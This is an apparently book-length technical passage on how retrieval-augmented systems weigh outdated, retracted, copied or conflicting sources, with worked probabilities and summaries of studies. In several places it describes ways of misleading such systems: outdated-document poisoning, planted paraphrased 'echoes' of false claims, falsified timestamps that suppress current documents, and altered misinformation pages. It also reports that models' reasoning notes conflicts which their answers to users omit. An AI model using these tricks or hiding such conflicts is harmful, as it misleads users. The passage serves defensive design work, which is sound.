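If such statements change 0.3 times a year on average, one that is two years old is still right with probability exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. The formula assumes the risk of change is constant. A rate of 0.3 a year is 0.025 a month, so about 97.5% of the statements stay right each month, and after 24 months the fraction still right is 0.975^24, or about 0.54. With steps shorter than a month, the result gets closer to 0.55.

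The formula is another way of writing a half-life, which equals 0.693 divided by the rate of change. At 0.3 changes a year, the half-life is 2.3 years. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an existing AI system, uses a half-life of 30 days. If that half-life described how long information stays valid, it would imply more than eight changes a year.

The model makes five assumptions:

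- The statement was correct at the start.
- Once it has changed, the old value never returns.
- The chance of a change is the same at every age and at every time of year.
- The rate is right for this kind of statement.
- Age runs from the last time that somebody who was in a position to know confirmed the statement.

The third assumption is often false. Both known rises in the ETA fee came in the second week of April, so a copy from March is much riskier in May than the formula implies. An even clearer example comes from *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023), which trains models to predict how long a fact will last and lowers confidence in an answer once that time has passed. The statement that the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens was certain to stay true for four years and then become false.

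A clinical guideline's risk of becoming outdated seems to rise with age. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review of 17 American guidelines estimated that one in ten was outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years. If the risk were constant and half were still outdated after 5.8 years, one in ten would be outdated in less than 11 months.

Wikipedia facts show the opposite pattern. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, studied the revision histories of 107 articles and found that the longer a fact had stood, the less likely it was to change. He uses a more general formula, the Weibull distribution:

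probability still valid = exp(−(age / τ)^κ)

Here τ sets the timescale and κ sets the shape. If κ is 1, the formula reduces to the simple model. If κ is below 1, as it was for Wikipedia, old facts are safer to rely on than under the simple model, and if κ is above 1, they are riskier.

Choosing the rate is harder than choosing the formula. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, with medians of 335 days for advice on drugs and 775 days for other treatments. The overall rate works out at 0.56 updates or withdrawals per recommendation per year. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* found that 25 of 113 Spanish recommendations on depression, obesity,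 prostate cancer and stroke possibly needed an update after four to five years, or about 0.05 per recommendation per year. A two-year-old recommendation would have a 32% chance of still being valid at the first rate and a 90% chance at the second.

That gap is partly due to the pandemic and partly due to what counts as a change. Of the 954 updates McFarlane and colleagues counted, 163 were minor, such as a repaired link. A new revision date therefore doesn't show that the earlier advice has lapsed.

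In Karhade's tests, applying one decay rate to all facts performed 18 times worse than ignoring age. His example is a cancer patient whose record contains a genetic mutation found in 2021 and a scan from 2023. The mutation is still there, but the scan is out of date because the disease has since progressed. A uniform rate still penalises the mutation more because it was found earlier. *Chronofy* (2026) likewise found that the best decay setting ranged from 0 for stable diagnoses to 10 for political events.

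The fifth assumption, which is easy to overlook, is that a value's age runs from when it was last confirmed. When a nurse retakes a patient's blood pressure and gets the same result, Karhade's method counts the value's age from the new reading. Similarly, if a ministry keeps its fee page up to date and the page is live today, the ministry is still asserting the fee, even if it last revised the page months ago. A live page on an abandoned blog provides no such confirmation, so its age runs from the day the blogger wrote it.

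### Outdated facts in the model's memory

A model's memory has no revision date, and it often contains both the old fact and the new one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models on 8,746 changes of office, such as a new head coach or chief executive. When the question gave no date, the models rated the former holder as the more likely answer in 53–54% of cases.

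In 4–10% of the cases in which the researchers judged that the model could produce the new name, it still gave the old one. Adding a date to the question ("As of 2024, who is ...") corrected 61–81% of these errors. This takes only one line, so a system might as well include the question's date in every prompt. The benefit is limited, though, because most outdated answers were not errors of this kind. The researchers also couldn't reliably detect these errors automatically, and a system that can't detect when its memory is outdated needs to retrieve a document.

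### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

An outdated document can lead a model to answer wrongly even when it remembers the correct answer, although retrieval is meant to correct outdated memory. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions whose correct answer has changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of the medical questions concerns beta-blockers, which doctors once routinely prescribed after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally. The researchers took the old and new answers to each question from official sources that carried a date.

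The models first answered the questions without any document, then with one that supported the old answer. When a neutral heading gave only the document's year, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Nineteen more answers became wrong in each model, and none improved. This is a practical risk because designers who want answers to stay close to the sources would naturally use such a prompt.

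With that instruction, and a heading that called the document the "most current" one, the flip rates varied a great deal by subject.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were no more reliable when given outdated documents. GPT-5.5, which is much stronger than any of these, answered 92–100% of the questions correctly without a document, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It lost a smaller share of its correct answers in law (12 of 46) and in the two small samples on software (2 of 18) and policy (2 of 15). The paper doesn't make clear whether the prompt told GPT-5.5 to follow the document. If it did, the model may have made some of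 the 74 errors by following that instruction, and a neutral prompt would probably have caused fewer.

Language models are often right to follow a retrieved document over their memory. When given up-to-date medical documents, six models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of 87 questions, and none of their previously correct answers became wrong. But the models follow outdated documents almost as readily as current ones.

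To isolate this weakness, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals whose changeover date they could verify. Each model read the same old document twice, once with an evaluation date on which it still applied and once with a date after it had lapsed. The measure is

applicability gap = share of old answers while the document applies − share of old answers after it has lapsed

A model that always switched correctly would score 100 points, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

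| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The low scores in the first column reflect missing information, not just bad reasoning. A model can't infer from a 2019 document and a 2026 question that the advice lapsed in 2023 unless it remembers the change. When the end date is stated, the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models do almost perfectly. Experiments that altered the models' internal activations confirmed this by showing that the components that carried the effect of the evaluation date also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. The difficult part for a designer is finding the end date.

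They also tried to keep outdated documents away from the model. For each question, the index held one current document and two outdated ones, and a re-ranker scored them by this rule:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains wording about replacing earlier guidance

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the flip rates of Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o by 4.6 to 10.0 points in medicine and law, a modest gain that left the rates between 53% and 61%. Without dates, the effect ranged from a 4-point improvement to a 1.1-point worsening. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document, so anyone who can falsify a date, for example by replacing a time stamp, can use this defence to suppress current documents.

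### Collection dates in the prompt

A prompt may also include the date on which a crawler collected each copy. This date is irrelevant to which version is current, but it can change a model's answer. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests models on two revisions of the same Wikipedia page, given with their revision times. In one example, the August 2024 revision lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris at the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 revision lists him at the Boston Bruins. The question is which team he was on as of 16 July 2025, after both revisions, so the correct answer is Boston.

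The researchers first gave the newer revision a collection date of 16 July and the older one 17 July, then swapped the dates and changed nothing else. Across 595 pages, the swap cut accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open-weight models, which mostly gave the older answer instead. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. Such dates can occur in practice, because a crawler may fetch an old mirror of a page a day after fetching the newer official page.

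Oh and colleagues tested several possible explanations on smaller sets of pages:

- The models might have misunderstood the field. But an instruction not to choose by collection date left losses of 37.9 to 50.8 points, and a statement that both texts were archived revisions left losses of 42.2 to 57.8.
- They might have preferred whichever copy the crawler collected first. But the losses were still 29.0 to 39.6 points when the other date was the day before the question's date, so that the older revision became the later one collected.
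- They might have been recalling the old answer. But the losses exceeded 92 points on invented records, which no model could have remembered.

The losses almost disappeared when both collection dates were months after the question's date. The models therefore seem to favour a text with a date at or very near the one in the question, whatever that date describes. This may also explain why models responded strongly to dates here but hardly at all in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, where neither date was an easy match and the models would have had to know when the advice lapsed.

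Two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did much better. They lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points on 128 Wikipedia pages, which is too little to distinguish from no loss. On the invented records, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points at its low-effort setting, but mainly because it gave longer answers or mentioned both versions. Only one of its 256 answers contained just the older version. Reasoning before answering probably helps, since it reduced the loss of the open model Qwen3.5 from 30.1 points to 11.1. But Nemotron 3 Nano lost 51.8 points even though it also reasons. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of outdated documents on the two frontier models, so their resistance to a misleading collection date doesn't show that they would recognise advice that no longer applies.

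Even a true collection date can reduce accuracy. When both revisions carried the same real date, the models scored 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than with no collection-date field, although the difference was statistically clear in only three of the five. Designers should keep the collection date in the system's records, where it documents custody, and leave it out of the prompt.

Choosing the revision before the model reads anything is better still. A simple program that passed on only the latest revision from before the date in the question raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points on questions about the earlier of two dates. This method requires knowing which texts are versions of the same page, and it will miss a later correction of an old mistake.

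### Retracted papers, overruled cases and superseded guidelines

When a document loses its authority, its use for questions about the past depends on how it lost that authority. The US Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision required judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades, until the Court overruled it in 2024. It is still the right source on how American courts treated agencies in 2010. Similarly, a superseded guideline is the right source on whether a doctor followed the accepted advice of the time. By contrast, a paper retracted for fabricated data was never good evidence for its findings, even before the retraction, though it is still evidence of what its authors claimed.

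Readers can't tell from any of these documents that it has been withdrawn unless someone adds a notice, and models' memories are a poor substitute for one. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. The models labelled 82–88% of them as not retracted. Their explanations often cited the absence of any sign of retraction in the text, which suggests that they had relied only on the text provided.

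A label in the text worked much better. Thelwall's comparison set happened to include three papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, and the models recognised the retractions in eight of nine answers. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the finding that an explicit end date helps. A system that separates passages from their titles can lose such labels.

Web access alone does not ensure that a model will notice a retraction. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant papers, a summary of the article, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 articles. Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace,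 ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any article, and SciSpace's overviews included 8 of the 15 without a warning. The marking was strict: a tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction got no credit. Newer versions may do better, but a tool marketed to scientists does not necessarily check for retractions.

A low count of retracted sources can be misleading as well. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have used fewer retracted papers because it failed to find them.

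*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that a designer can compute from the public records of Retraction Watch and Crossref:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

An answer scores 0.95 if it has 20 supporting citations and one of them cites a retracted paper without a warning. The score rightly ignores retracted papers that an answer mentions as history. But 0.95 looks reassuring even if the whole answer depends on the retracted paper it cites as support, so the score is most useful on subjects where retractions are common.

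Lawyers also have to judge whether a case still applies. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. For that reason, its system searches defenders' own briefs and internal documents, which include alerts about overturned cases, rather than all case law.

The model must find the later decision and also understand how it affects the earlier one. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier cases and asked which cases they overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% of 236 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 71%. Some answers were partly right, such as those naming one of two overruled cases, and others confused the overruled case with one the opinion merely cited. GPT-5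 did worse on older opinions, scoring 82% on those since 1954 but 35% on those from before 1882.

When given both case names and asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" 55 times. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times, which is safer but of little use to a lawyer. Both models scored 100% when asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but the years alone are enough to answer that. Stronger models have been released since and would probably score higher. Even so, a system should get a case's status from a maintained legal database if it can, rather than have the model infer it from the opinion.

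### The order of the checks

Ahmed and colleagues recommend that systems store effective dates, validity intervals and links from old documents to their replacements. If these data don't exist, a system has to look for them in a set order, because each step depends on the one before. No study appears to have tested the full sequence. Suppose a user asks in December 2026 about a hospital's visiting hours, and the search returns a page that the hospital last revised in December 2024.

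1. **Find the question's date.** The user wants to visit now, so the date is December 2026. If the user were disputing a parking fine from a visit in March 2025, the date would be March 2025. When the wording leaves the date open, the system can assume the present and mention this in the answer.
2. **Find the validity interval.** The system looks for phrases such as "from 1 May" or "until further notice", and for effective dates in the metadata. If the page stated that its hours applied until June 2026, the system would put that end date in the prompt in plain words and search for the new hours. This page gives no end date.
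3. **Look for a successor document.** The system searches the hospital's own site for a newer page or notice. For a paper it would check for a retraction, for a case a later ruling, and for a guideline a replacement.
4. **Otherwise, state the age.** The answer gives the hours, adds that they come from a page last revised in December 2024, and mentions that a search found nothing newer.

The third step's extra search is useful even when it finds nothing. If visiting hours change 0.3 times a year, the two-year-old page has a 55% chance of still being right. Suppose the search would find a newer page 80% of the time if the hours had changed. Finding no newer page is then five times as likely if the hours haven't changed as if they have, so an empty search raises the chance that the old page is right to 86%. That is probably good enough for planning a visit, but someone with a long journey should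 still call first.

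## Weighing sources that disagree

Two competent, up-to-date sources can give different answers, so a system should check whether they really disagree before deciding which to believe. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google search for "When did Toyota first come?" that returned snippets giving 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different things, such as separate divisions of the company and its first cars.

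A system can catch such cases by stating who or what each answer is about, where, when, and by what measure before comparing them. The ETA fees of £16 and £20 don't conflict once each is given with the dates it applied. King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the world's biggest by area, while Atlanta's airport is the biggest by passenger numbers. Driving may be faster than the bus in one city and slower in another. Two birth years for the same name may belong to two people, whose occupations or birthplaces would probably tell them apart. Cattan and colleagues treat answers as compatible if one person could reasonably agree with all of them at once.

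Some conflicts remain after this test. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that 25% of open-domain questions lead to contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous.

### What each kind of conflict calls for

Cattan and colleagues had experts label 458 questions, each with about nine search results, by why the results disagreed. Each type of disagreement calls for a different kind of answer.

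| Type | Example | What the answer should do | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The Titanic sailed in "April 1912" or on "10th April 1912" | State the answer plainly, without hedging | 161 |
| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving | Combine the partial answers, but not as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the debate neutrally | 115 |
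| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure, perhaps mentioning older ones | 62 |
| Misinformation | When season 5 of *Prison Break* came out | Ignore the false source | 5 |

The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches. Even the misinformation example looks like an honest mistake, because the false release date, 30 May 2017, is the date another source gives for the end of the season.

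The third type is too broad because it includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and questions such as whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. A neutral summary suits the first question. For the second, a large trial should count for more than a small one, and giving both sides equal space would mislead the reader.

The six model set-ups that Cattan and colleagues tested gave the expected kind of answer 59–68% of the time with an ordinary prompt. Telling the models the correct type raised this by 24 points on average, but having them predict the type first raised it by only 9. Contested questions were the biggest problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning described the debate properly in 36% of these cases, and it sometimes expressed doubt when the sources agreed.

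A later paper, *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used 406 of the same questions and suggests a smaller benefit. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the type of conflict correctly 70% of the time. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers, 87.9% were of the expected kind when it was given no conflict type, 91.6% with a predicted type and 95.3% with the correct one. When a second AI judge assessed the answers, correct types gave a significant benefit but predicted types did not. Classifying the conflict is therefore worthwhile mainly if the classifier is accurate.

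A single false page is particularly hard to notice. Khatri and colleagues took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and, in each set of sources, changed one page to state a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of the altered sets as misinformation, and 3% of the unaltered ones. Cheaper classifiers that output only probabilities mostly did worse when judged by their most probable label. But they usually gave misinformation a higher probability for altered sets than for unaltered ones, so a designer could have the system check the sources more closely whenever that probability passes a fairly low threshold.

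### Combining the evidence

If the conflict is real and the question has one correct answer, the system has to weigh the sources. Bayes' rule in its odds form extends the likelihood ratio to several sources:

odds after = odds before × ratio for source 1 × ratio for source 2 × ...

Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, which are equally likely beforehand. One source, which is right 90% of the time on such questions, gives X. Its ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9 to 1 for X. Six other sources, each right 60% of the time, give Y. Each has a ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.6, or two-thirds, which lowers the odds on X.

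| The six sources | Odds on X | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 × (2/3)⁶ = 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Copies of one another, counted once | 9 × 2/3 = 6 | 0.86 |

The best answer changes from Y to X, even though the words on every page are the same. Multiplying all the ratios is correct only if the sources are independent given the truth, meaning that once the true answer is known, what one source said doesn't help predict what another said.

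Usually a system can't be sure whether sources copied. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that all six copied a single source, and a 90% chance that they are independent. It might seem that X should end up only slightly above 0.44, but its probability is 0.79. Six independent sources of this quality would all give Y only 4.7% of the time even if Y were true, whereas copies always agree. Unanimity among mediocre sources is therefore evidence of copying. (This assumes that the search didn't select the six because they agreed.)

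The result also depends heavily on the accuracy figures, which in practice are guesses. If the six are independent, raising their assumed accuracy from 60% to 70% lowers the probability of X from 0.44 to 0.05. If they are copies, the same change lowers it only from 0.86 to 0.79.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, which makes independent agreement much stronger evidence. With five equally likely answers, a source that is right 60% of the time gives any particular wrong answer only 10% of the time. If six of these sources give Y and one source that is right 90% of the time gives X, the probability that X is correct is below 0.001 when the six are independent and 0.80 when they are copies. Mistaking copies for independent sources is therefore an even worse error on an open question than on a yes-or-no one.

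### When agreement among experts adds weight

The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed a similar problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), in which a novice hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the subject directly. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, qualifications and other assessments of the two experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. For example, a novice can't check an astronomer's calculations but can see whether a predicted eclipse happens.

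The experts' arguments are harder to use, because a novice may not understand the premises. But a novice can notice whether one expert answers the other's objections, which Goldman treats as indirect evidence of expertise. This evidence is probably weaker on the web, where anyone can have a language model write a fluent rebuttal.

On agreement, Goldman argues that a follower who believes whatever a leader says adds nothing. In probabilities, such a follower satisfies

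P(follower agrees | leader asserts it, and it is true) = P(follower agrees | leader asserts it, and it is false)

The likelihood ratio is then 1, no matter how many followers there are. But a source doesn't have to be completely independent for its agreement to count as evidence. Suppose a newspaper editor checks an agency's stories and prints 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio for a printed story is 1.5, so the editor's agreement counts as much as that of an independent source that is right 60% of the time on a two-answer question.

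David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that agreement can add weight even without this kind of independence. Followers who accept everything their leader says may still have chosen the leader well, in which case their number is evidence that the leader is reliable. This seems right, but their number supports the leader's general reliability, not each separate claim. If hundreds of newspapers pay for an agency's stories, that is some reason to think the agency is accurate. A system that already has a good estimate of the agency's accuracy shouldn't count the newspapers as further evidence each time they reprint a story.

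### Detecting copies

The simplest methods compare wording. In 1997 the computer scientist Andrei Broder proposed breaking each document into overlapping runs of words and measuring

resemblance = runs found in both documents / distinct runs found in either

If two pages contain 200 distinct runs of words between them and share 150, their resemblance is 0.75, which is far too high to be chance. This method catches syndicated articles and pasted text but misses paraphrases.

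Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava, 2009) bases a statistical method on the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Careful sources will often agree on the truth without copying, but they should seldom make the same error.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two sites list facts about the same companies. Entries that a site compiles independently are right 80% of the time, and every fact has ten equally likely wrong values. If one site copies from the other, it copies 80% of its entries.

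| The two entries | Probability if independent | Probability if one site copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Both wrong, with the same value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

If the chance of copying was 1% beforehand, one shared error raises it to 29% and two raise it to 94%. The minister's misspelt name in the unemployment example was strong evidence of copying for the same reason.

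Estimating which sources copied and estimating which entries are wrong each depend on the other, so the method alternates between the two estimates until they stop changing. Some errors are also much more common than others. Ten bloggers may each independently repeat a popular misconception, so a shared misprinted digit is better evidence of copying than a widespread myth.

Neither method will detect that two accurate, carefully written articles rely on the same study. For that, a system has to follow their citations and group the pages by the source of their evidence. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distinguish shared from independent evidence on their own. The models received fictional claims with supporting evidence linked in a graph. The evidence reached the claim by one path from one study, by five paths from one study, or by five paths from five studies,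 with the same wording in both five-path versions. The table gives the models' average probability that the claim was true.

| Model | One path, one study | Five paths, one study | Five paths, five studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3 4B gave repetition almost as much weight as real corroboration. Qwen3 8B and GPT-5-mini did better, raising their probabilities only for additional studies, though repetition oddly lowered them. When the models explored the graph themselves, redundant paths made all four waste more steps on evidence they had already seen.

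Wang and colleagues grouped equivalent paths by origin before Qwen3 4B read them. The model then almost stopped responding to repetition but still responded to additional studies. They also trained the model to seek distinct origins. This raised its accuracy on the fictional claims by 41.5 points, about four more than grouping did, but the model stopped searching earlier and became less accurate on real scientific claims. Grouping doesn't require training the model and looks like the better first step, as long as the system has recorded where each piece of evidence came from.

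### Copies that end the search

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can sway a model that has read both sides, but it can also stop a system from finding the better source. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) studied search agents, which are models that decide for themselves what to look up and when to stop. For each question, a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages included a primary passage that contained the answer. The researchers left this passage in place and added up to eight paraphrases of a false claim, which they call echoes.

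Among open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and agents trained specifically to search, one echo typically overturned 29–48% of previously correct answers, and eight echoes overturned 58–73%. Larger models were no more resistant. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, ran about 1.9 searches per question with eight echoes, instead of 2.5, because it stopped once a passage gave an answer.

Yang and colleagues then compared runs in which an agent had retrieved the primary passage with runs in which it hadn't. The three agents they analysed found the passage in 53–72% of runs with one echo but only 20–31% with eight. When they found it, they adopted the false answer 25–34% of the time with eight echoes, no more than with one. When they missed it, they adopted the false answer 70–85% of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the questions on which agents found the passage may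 have been easier. Still, it suggests that telling a model to discount repetition will be of limited use if the copies have pushed the best source out of its results. The system should group the copies and then search again for the claim's origin.

Finding a better source doesn't always lead a model to the right answer. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes runs in which GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the figure from a false article at the top of the results.

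### The document or the model's memory

A model's memory is another source, but it may not be independent of the documents the model retrieves. If a popular page is wrong, the model may have learned the error from that page or its copies. In that case, agreement between the model and the page would be little evidence that the claim is true.

Early experiments found that models gave documents heavy weight. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), Xie, Zhang and colleagues reported that models readily accepted a coherent document that contradicted their memory if it was the only evidence, but tended to favour the side that matched their memory when they received documents on both sides. In other tests from the period, researchers altered the answers in documents by small or large amounts. Six models, including GPT-4o, replaced their own correct answers with the altered ones more than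 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered value was implausible, and more often when they had been unsure of their own answer. Both tendencies are consistent with Bayes' rule, but the overall rate was much too high.

Later models have the same weakness when the errors are plausible. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 86 questions about health, psychology and economics that they could already answer reliably. Each question came with a generated document that argued for a plausible wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models chose the document's answer in most cases. They accepted false claims much less often on FaithEval, an older benchmark whose false claims are more obvious.

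Across this test and two older benchmarks, only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user, so a designer who can read the reasoning could search it for conflicts that the answer leaves out. In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to catch.

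The form of the evidence also affects how much weight models give it. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on text and on knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities. Qwen3 8B's score fell from 86 to 22 out of 100 when the conflicting evidence came as graph entries, but only to 76 when it came as text. A database entry deserves that much more weight than text only if somebody maintains the database carefully.

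### Authority against quality of evidence

In most of these tests, the conflicting document had no particular authority. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) varied both the authority of the source and the quality of its evidence. Four models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a claim that contradicted its own view. The researchers attributed this claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO), and cited one of four kinds of evidence for it, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomised trial of 8,200. The models then rated the original claim again, ten times for each of the 16 combinations of source and evidence.

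Qi and Lerman's measure is

trust elasticity = points moved towards the new claim / (authority level × evidence level)

Both levels range from 1 to 4. The table gives the averages for claims that were clearly false, exaggerated a real effect, or stated a reasonable point in absolute terms.

| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
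| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

They conclude that models are immune to persuasion on clearly false claims, but this is partly a result of the formula. If the WHO and the best trial move a model by two points, the elasticity is 2 divided by 16, or 0.125, which looks negligible. The same movement in response to a Reddit user with a pilot study would score 2 divided by 1, or 2. In the raw ratings, all four models moved one to two points towards accepting the false claims when the source was the WHO, which is a large movement for claims such as 5G signals breaking bonds in human DNA.

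Some change in the models' views would be reasonable if the WHO had really announced such a trial, but the models had no evidence of this beyond the prompt. Authority also partly made up for poor evidence. When the evidence was weak, GPT-4o changed its view more for the more authoritative source in about 75% of comparisons, and Llama did so in about 34%. These are older or smaller models, and each wrote the arguments against its own view, so the differences between them may partly reflect how persuasively they wrote. A system would do better to verify the attribution first and then assess the study, instead of relying on the source's reputation for both.

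### Answering, reporting the disagreement or abstaining

Once a system has estimated the probability p that its best answer is right, whether it should give that answer depends on the cost of an error. Yang and colleagues score a correct answer as +1, abstaining (declining to answer) as 0, and a wrong answer as −λ. The expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is above zero only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

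If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9. In the example with seven sources, X has a probability of 0.86 if the six are copies. That is high enough to answer a trivia question, but not to answer a drug dose question whose threshold is 0.9.

Reporting the disagreement is often better than abstaining. Suppose that a fair account of both answers is worth r to the user, somewhere between 0 and 1. Giving a single answer is then the best choice only if

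p > (λ + r) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 4 and r at 0.2, the threshold is 0.84, so a system that gives X a probability of 0.86 would answer X. With λ at 9, the threshold rises to 0.92, and the same system should report both answers. r is high for a pharmacist who can check the dose, and low or even negative for a frightened patient who has to act at once. Systems shouldn't report both answers out of habit, because a reader who sees a caveat on every answer will learn to ignore caveats.

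The threshold applies only to questions with one correct answer. For a contested question of values, the response should describe the debate no matter how confident the model is. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs its model not to abstain merely because sources disagree if it can base an answer on them and acknowledge the conflict. Abstaining makes more sense when no retrieved document answers the question or the only ones that do are unreliable.

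A model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of p. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that GPT-4o, answering school mathematics problems without supporting evidence, reported an average confidence of 92% but got 24% right. On science questions, conflicting evidence lowered its confidence from 93% to 88% and its accuracy from 73% to 68%. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) cites earlier work showing that confidence matches accuracy poorly when passages disagree. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but designers should still measure how often a model is right at each level of confidence, using questions on which the sources conflict.

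Training can also make a model less likely to abstain. Many search agents learn from a reward that counts only correct answers, so a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. When Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence for a set of questions, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 47% of them before such training and on 3–14% afterwards.

A training method can cancel the effect of a penalty for errors. One common method compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. When every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, raising the penalty λ increases the differences and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the size of λ has no effect. With λ at only 0.1, which sets the threshold for answering at 9%, this method made the model abstain on 61–79% of the questions it could have answered from the collection.

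Yang and colleagues left out the division. They first trained the model on examples of searching past echoes, then rewarded it for finding the primary passage. After this training, eight echoes overturned 29–31% of the model's correct answers, a rate 30 to 44 percentage points lower than for the seven existing search agents. The model still found the primary passage in about a quarter of runs with eight echoes.

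## Recognising and limiting planted sources

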